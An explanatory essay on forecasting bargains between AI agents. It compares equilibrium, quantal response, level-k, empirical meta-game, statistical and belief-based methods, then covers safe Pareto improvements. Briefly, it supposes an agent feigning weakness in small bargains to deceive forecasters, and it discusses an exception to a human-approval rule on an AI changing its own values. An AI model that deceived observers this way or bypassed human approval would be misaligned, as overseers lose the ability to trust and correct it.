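A defender of equilibrium can reply that deciding whether to look is another move that game theory can include. Suppose each agent in the 40/60 game either looks or asks for 60 blind. An agent that looks gets 40 whether or not the other does. The payoffs are then the same as in the original game, with looking in place of asking for 40. In two of the three equilibria, one agent looks and the other stays blind. Equilibrium theory can therefore account for agents that prefer to remain uninformed.

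The predicted failure rate can be lower in the larger game. If two lookers who meet can toss a coin over who gets the 60, each averages 50. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent then goes blind one time in five, and 4 percent of talks fail, compared with 11 percent in the original game.

But even with the decision to look added to the game, a forecaster still needs a reason to think that each agent will correctly anticipate whether the other looks. If both are 90 percent sure that the other will look, each expects 54 from going blind and 49 from looking, so both go blind and get nothing. An agent could try to find out whether its counterpart has gone blind, but if it checks, others can push it into giving way.

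Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't solve this either. DiGiovanni considers it an improvement, but it allows only for uncertainty about private information. In these bargains, the agents are uncertain about each other's choice of program.

Equilibrium is a better predictor when many AIs make many similar bargains and can learn how often blind demands succeed. In the version where lookers always get 40, a blind demand averages more than 40 if fewer than a third of agents go blind, so other agents have a reason to copy it. If more than a third go blind, it averages less, and some will stop. The share should therefore move toward a third, where one bargain in nine fails. The mixed equilibrium would then predict the overall failure rate well, but not which bargains would fail.

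Two powerful AIs that meet once over something irreplaceable won't get this feedback. Earlier competition might have removed the most reckless agents, as gamblers who bet everything tend to go broke. Soto raises this possibility but notes that agents that always adapt to others might also lose most of their resources. Soto leaves open which kind would survive.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes another way to keep a notion of equilibrium, the "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely the other's choices match its own. Those beliefs can be false. Two agents that each put q at 0.8 and ask for 60 would seem to satisfy this condition and still get nothing, so a forecaster would need to know what the agents believe before using this equilibrium to predict their behavior.

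## What other methods can predict bargains between AI systems?

Two optimistic agents can each do what looks best to them and still end up with nothing, so a forecaster needs methods that don't assume the agents' expectations are correct, or that at least allow for error. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) points out that many studies check only whether a language model plays an equilibrium, which doesn't explain the behavior of models that don't. The table compares six alternatives.

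| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | Payoffs and a measure of how often agents make mistakes | How often each agent makes each demand | Fits to people and language models in simple games |
| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Payoffs, a naive starting move and the number of steps each agent reasons | Each agent's demand | Fits to people and language models, mostly in guessing games |
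| Empirical meta-games | Results of games between the actual agents | Which agents developers will choose | A study of nine language models dividing items |
| Statistical prediction | Records of past bargains | An agent's next offer or answer | Trials on 91 unfamiliar agents |
| Belief-based analysis | A range of beliefs the agents might hold | A range of outcomes | Argument only |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Agents that can verify each other's commitments | A limit on how badly failed talks can end | Mathematical proof only |

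### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, agents choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and expect the same of others. In the usual version, called logit, an agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λv(a)) / Σ exp(λv(b)).

Here v(a) is the average payoff from action a, given how the other side plays, and the sum covers all the agent's possible actions b. λ is the agent's precision. When λ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as λ rises, the agent comes closer to always playing a best reply.

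In the 40/60 game, asking for 40 earns 60p − 20 more on average than asking for 60, where p is the probability that the other side asks for 60. If both sides have the same p, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(60p − 20))).

With a precision of 0.05 per point, each side asks for 60 about 43 percent of the time, and talks fail about 18 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the exact mixed equilibrium.

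This model still assumes that each agent knows the other's true probabilities, and can still have several solutions. At a precision of 0.1, the 40/60 game has three. In one, each agent asks for 60 about 40 percent of the time, and 16 percent of talks fail. In the other two, one agent asks for 60 about 85 percent of the time and its opponent does so 4 percent of the time, so fewer than 4 percent of talks fail.

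Quantal response explains why people pursued the larger prize in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game, a pattern Nash equilibrium fails to predict. A larger prize makes an option more attractive, so players choose it more often. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that all six reasoning models it tested also responded to their own payoffs in games of this kind.

But a method that fits people well may fit AI systems poorly. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models in twelve simple two-player games that people had already played. They chose the precision that best fit each set of results, then measured the gap between predicted and observed play, with zero a perfect match. The average gap was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models. Exact equilibrium is the limiting case of infinite precision,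 so it couldn't have fit these games any better.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a more flexible model, which lets the players' choices depend on each other and allows a different amount of error for each action. It more than halved the gap for people, to 0.004, but reduced it only to 0.235 for AI pairs. None of the games involved bargaining, but the results suggest that language models differ from people in the kinds of mistakes they make, not just in how often they make them.

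A model's past behavior may predict its bargaining better than Nash equilibrium does. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) studied a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret number and claims to have that number or a higher one. In the equilibrium they calculated, players with low numbers bluff two thirds of the time. The language models' bluffing rates ranged from 11 to 73 percent. A bluffing rate fitted to each language model predicted its choices in held-out data at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response method the researchers tried.

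Even that rate can change with the prompt. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A fitted precision can also change with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) gave a language model a simple guessing task without an opponent. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowered the fitted precision from 13.25 to 8.93. A developer could therefore invalidate a forecast by changing one setting, without training a new model.

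### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Level-k models drop the assumption that agents anticipate each other correctly. A level-0 player follows a naive rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the 40/60 game, a level-1 agent thinks the other will ask for 60 half the time. It asks for 40, because asking for 60 would earn only 30 on average. A level-2 agent expects this and asks for 60, a level-3 agent asks for 40, and the requests keep alternating at higher levels. Two level-2 agents get nothing, while two level-3 agents reach a deal but leave 20 unclaimed. Misjudging the agents' level by one can therefore change the forecast from no deal to a deal, or the reverse.

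Cognitive hierarchy models make the forecast less abrupt by assuming a mixture of levels, with each player replying to the mixture of all the levels below its own. In the version that Camerer and colleagues published in 2004, the share of players at level k is

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!,

where τ is the average level. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a τ of 1.5, based on Camerer and colleagues' results with people, and notes that having to set this number in advance is the model's main limitation.

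With a τ of 1.5, 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. In the 40/60 game, level-1 players ask for 40. Level-2 players think only one player in five asks for 60, so they ask for 60. Players at every higher level think more than a third ask for 60, so they ask for 40. Overall, 36 percent of players ask for 60, counting half of those at level 0, and 13 percent of talks fail. This is close to the mixed equilibrium's 11 percent, even though most players have false beliefs about the others.

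*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reports that most estimates place people at levels 1 and 2. Language models vary more. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested them on guessing games in which people reason just under two steps ahead. A Claude model without extended reasoning mostly played at level 0 or 1, while OpenAI's o1 reasoned further ahead than people. *CHBench* (2025) fits a mixture of levels to each language model, so a model's level can vary between occasions.

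An agent's reasoning level is especially hard to infer from a bargain. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows that in a simple demand game, a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player. If level 0 asks for 30, level 1 asks for the remaining 70, and level 2 asks for 30 again. To tell the levels apart, Zhang and Sarkar changed the rules so that when demands clash, the lower demand still earns 80 percent of its value. Each level then asks for less than the level below it.

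Zhang and Sarkar had four models play this and three other games against opponents up to level 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models usually reasoned the right number of steps. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply in some games. A model's apparent level depends partly on the information it has about its opponent, so a level measured in one setting may not hold in another.

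The level can also change with a model's size. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that a model's size sets its level. Each model's level stayed roughly the same within a game. Over ten rounds of paying into a shared fund, people gradually contributed less, but models of every size contributed the same or more. If this holds for bargaining, one estimate of a model's level could last for a whole negotiation but not for the model's next release.

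### Games between whole agents

Forecasters can also measure how agents bargain with each other without modeling their reasoning. In an empirical meta-game, researchers treat each whole agent as one strategy, play every agent against every other many times, and record the average payoffs in a table.

Suppose two developers can each deploy a Firm agent or a Flexible one, and test games produce these average payoffs, with the first developer's payoff first:

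| | Second developer picks Firm | Second developer picks Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer picks Firm** | 20, 20 | 60, 35 |
| **First developer picks Flexible** | 35, 60 | 45, 45 |

The better agent to use is Firm against a Flexible opponent and Flexible against a Firm one. If many developers can switch agents as they see the results, the switching should stop when half of them use each agent, because the two then earn the same. The forecaster can then predict the overall failure rate from how often each pairing failed in the tests.

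This is still a Nash equilibrium, but in the developers' choice of agent. Neither Firm nor Flexible has to play a best reply within a negotiation. It is more plausible that developers choose best replies, because they can compare a few products more easily than an agent can compare every possible strategy. But owners in Project Deal didn't notice that weaker agents were getting them worse deals. The problem of multiple equilibria can also return. With only two developers, there is one equilibrium where the first picks Firm and the second picks Flexible, and another where they do the reverse.

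In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents that followed simple rules. The agents divided a set of items that each agent valued differently. The researchers calculated equilibria from the results and estimated how much sampling error affected their conclusions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total gains and fairness and were the least exploitable.

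One rigid strategy, called Tough, exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Those models would have looked stronger without Tough in the payoff table, so the forecast depends on whether researchers include the agents that developers will use. Smithline and colleagues also found that adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced obvious mistakes, so even a new prompt can make the measured payoffs out of date. Researchers also have to test each new model against all the others, and the new model may change which agents developers choose.

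### Predicting an agent from its record

A forecaster who already knows which two agents will meet can try to predict their next moves statistically. In a simple example, Srivastava and Aqlan estimated what opponents in the GLEE Competition would accept. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests whether a few past games are enough to predict an unfamiliar agent.

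They trained their predictor on the 13 language models in the GLEE benchmark and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a contest in December 2025. These agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts, rules and control code. They gave the predictor up to 16 of an agent's earlier games, but not its prompt or code, and had it predict whether the agent would accept an offer or what the agent would offer next.

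The system puts each decision in a row of a table, with the state of the game, the earlier offers and a numerical summary of the conversation. A small language model also reads the game. The system uses the model's internal activity rather than its answer, because the activity may contain useful information that the answer leaves out. A separate program trained to make predictions from tables then combines all this with the records of other agents.

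The table shows how well three methods predicted acceptance after 16 games. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Bargaining | Price negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Without the small language model | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

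For a $10,000 split, adding the small language model reduced the typical error in predicting the next offer from $552 to $473. In price negotiations, it barely improved predictions of offers.

Knowing which agent was bargaining helped predict its behavior. Removing the label that identified which games the agent itself had played lowered the score from 0.831 to 0.779. Information about the rules and payoffs helped too. In price negotiations, removing the information about the state of the game lowered one version's score from 0.826 to 0.615. The study didn't compare its system with an equilibrium forecast, so it doesn't show whether the statistical method would do better, or by how much.

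Predicting one move is also easier than predicting a deal. Forecasting a whole negotiation requires predicting each side's moves in turn, and early errors would affect every later prediction. Shapira and colleagues treated each new version that a team submitted as a separate agent, which is sensible because records of an old version may mislead after an update. An agent that knows others are studying it could concede in small bargains to appear weak before a large one. There may be no relevant records for two advanced AIs that have never made binding commitments at high stakes.

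### Starting from the agents' beliefs

Without such records, a forecaster can still consider what the agents might reasonably believe about each other. DiGiovanni takes this approach to AIs that can bind themselves in advance. The forecaster doesn't have to assume that the beliefs are correct or settle on one set of them.

In the 40/60 game, an agent asks for 60 if it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that the other will do the same, and talks fail if both ask for 60. Suppose a forecaster judges that each agent has a 30 percent chance of being this optimistic. Talks fail 9 percent of the time if the agents' beliefs are unrelated, and 30 percent of the time if the agents are always optimistic together, perhaps because they had similar training. If they are never optimistic together, talks never fail. A forecaster who doesn't know how the beliefs are related can therefore predict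 only that the failure rate is between 0 and 30 percent. If each agent's chance of optimism is 70 percent, the range is 40 to 70 percent, so the same forecaster can be certain that the failure rate is high.

It is hard to find out what the agents believe. Researchers can ask today's models or read their written reasoning, but neither necessarily reveals what drives a model's choice. The beliefs of future AIs are even harder to estimate, and new training data or news of a recent clash could change them. A cautious forecaster will allow for a wide range of beliefs, but the range of predicted outcomes may then be too wide to be useful.

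### Limiting the damage without predicting the demands

Even if the agents' demands are too difficult to predict, it may be possible to limit the damage when they clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for this purpose. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Both avoid the cost of fighting, whatever strategies would have led them to war.

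Renegotiation programs apply this idea to agents that can verify each other's commitments. Such a program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other side also has a renegotiation program, it proposes an outcome that is better for both than the one that would normally follow failed talks. Against any other kind of program, it bargains as it would without renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands, but if the talks failed, they would compete for control without the device.

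In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that agents can have reason to adopt such programs even if they can't predict each other's demands. Macé and colleagues explain the result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. The result guarantees each agent at least what it would get from its least favorite efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no alternative would help one side without hurting the other. In the 40/60 game, the efficient deals are 60–40, 40–60 and lotteries between them, so each agent is guaranteed at least 40.

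Suppose both agents ask for 60. Each program then lists the outcomes it would accept instead of failure. If A lists only 60–40 and B lists only 40–60, they have no outcome in common. The programs can fix this if each adds outcomes that give the other side exactly 40 and its own side at least 40. A's list now runs from 40–40 to 60–40, and B's from 40–40 to 40–60, so both include 40–40.

A loses nothing by adding these outcomes, because A prefers each of them to failure. B gets only the 40 it could have had by conceding, so it has no reason to provoke a clash to reach the fallback. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If the lists share several outcomes, the programs use a rule to pick an efficient one. Under the proof's conditions, neither agent does worse for having added outcomes.

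Earlier work by Matthew Rabin and others showed that bargainers get at least this much in equilibrium, when they know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result holds without that knowledge, but it assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, choose their programs independently, and believe that the other side won't punish them for offering the fallback.

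The guarantee is most useful when failing to agree is worse than giving in. If two nations can divide a territory in any way, each nation's least favorite efficient deal gives it no territory, which is still much better than a war that destroys both. But when failed talks leave both sides with nothing, as in an ordinary demand game where any split is possible, the guarantee is also zero and adds no protection. The proof also doesn't show that agents will agree on anything better than the guarantee, because some beliefs that fit its assumptions give them no reason to.

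### Would agents adopt the fallback?

A fallback may encourage agents to demand more, because they lose less when their demands clash. In the 40/60 game's mixed equilibrium, each agent averages 40. If a fallback gives both agents 40 whenever they clash, and neither changes its behavior, the average rises to 44.4. But asking for 60 now earns either 60 or 40, so it is never worse than asking for 40. If both agents switch to asking for 60 every time, each always gets 40, the same as its average without the fallback.

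An agent may therefore refuse the fallback unless it can tell that its counterpart hasn't raised its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two possible tests. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart accepts the fallback. Under foreknowledge independence, it also demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that always asks for 60, but would have asked for 50 if it had expected no fallback, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled which test is necessary.

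The Center on Long-Term Risk also questions the assumption that agents won't punish each other for offering a fallback. An agent that can see only whether its counterpart uses such programs, and not exactly how they work, might bargain harder against all agents that use them. One of the algorithms in the 2024 paper needs revision because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which lets other agents exploit it. It is also unclear how far the result holds when one agent commits first and the other responds.

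The guarantee doesn't depend on the agents' original demands, so it should still hold after an update that makes a model tougher or more generous. But it fails if the update removes the renegotiation program, or if the other side can no longer verify how the new version would behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out.

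Some of those decisions could look like sensible precautions. One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten this goal instead of something that matters. Suppose a developer forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a narrow exception for when the AI cannot reach any humans.
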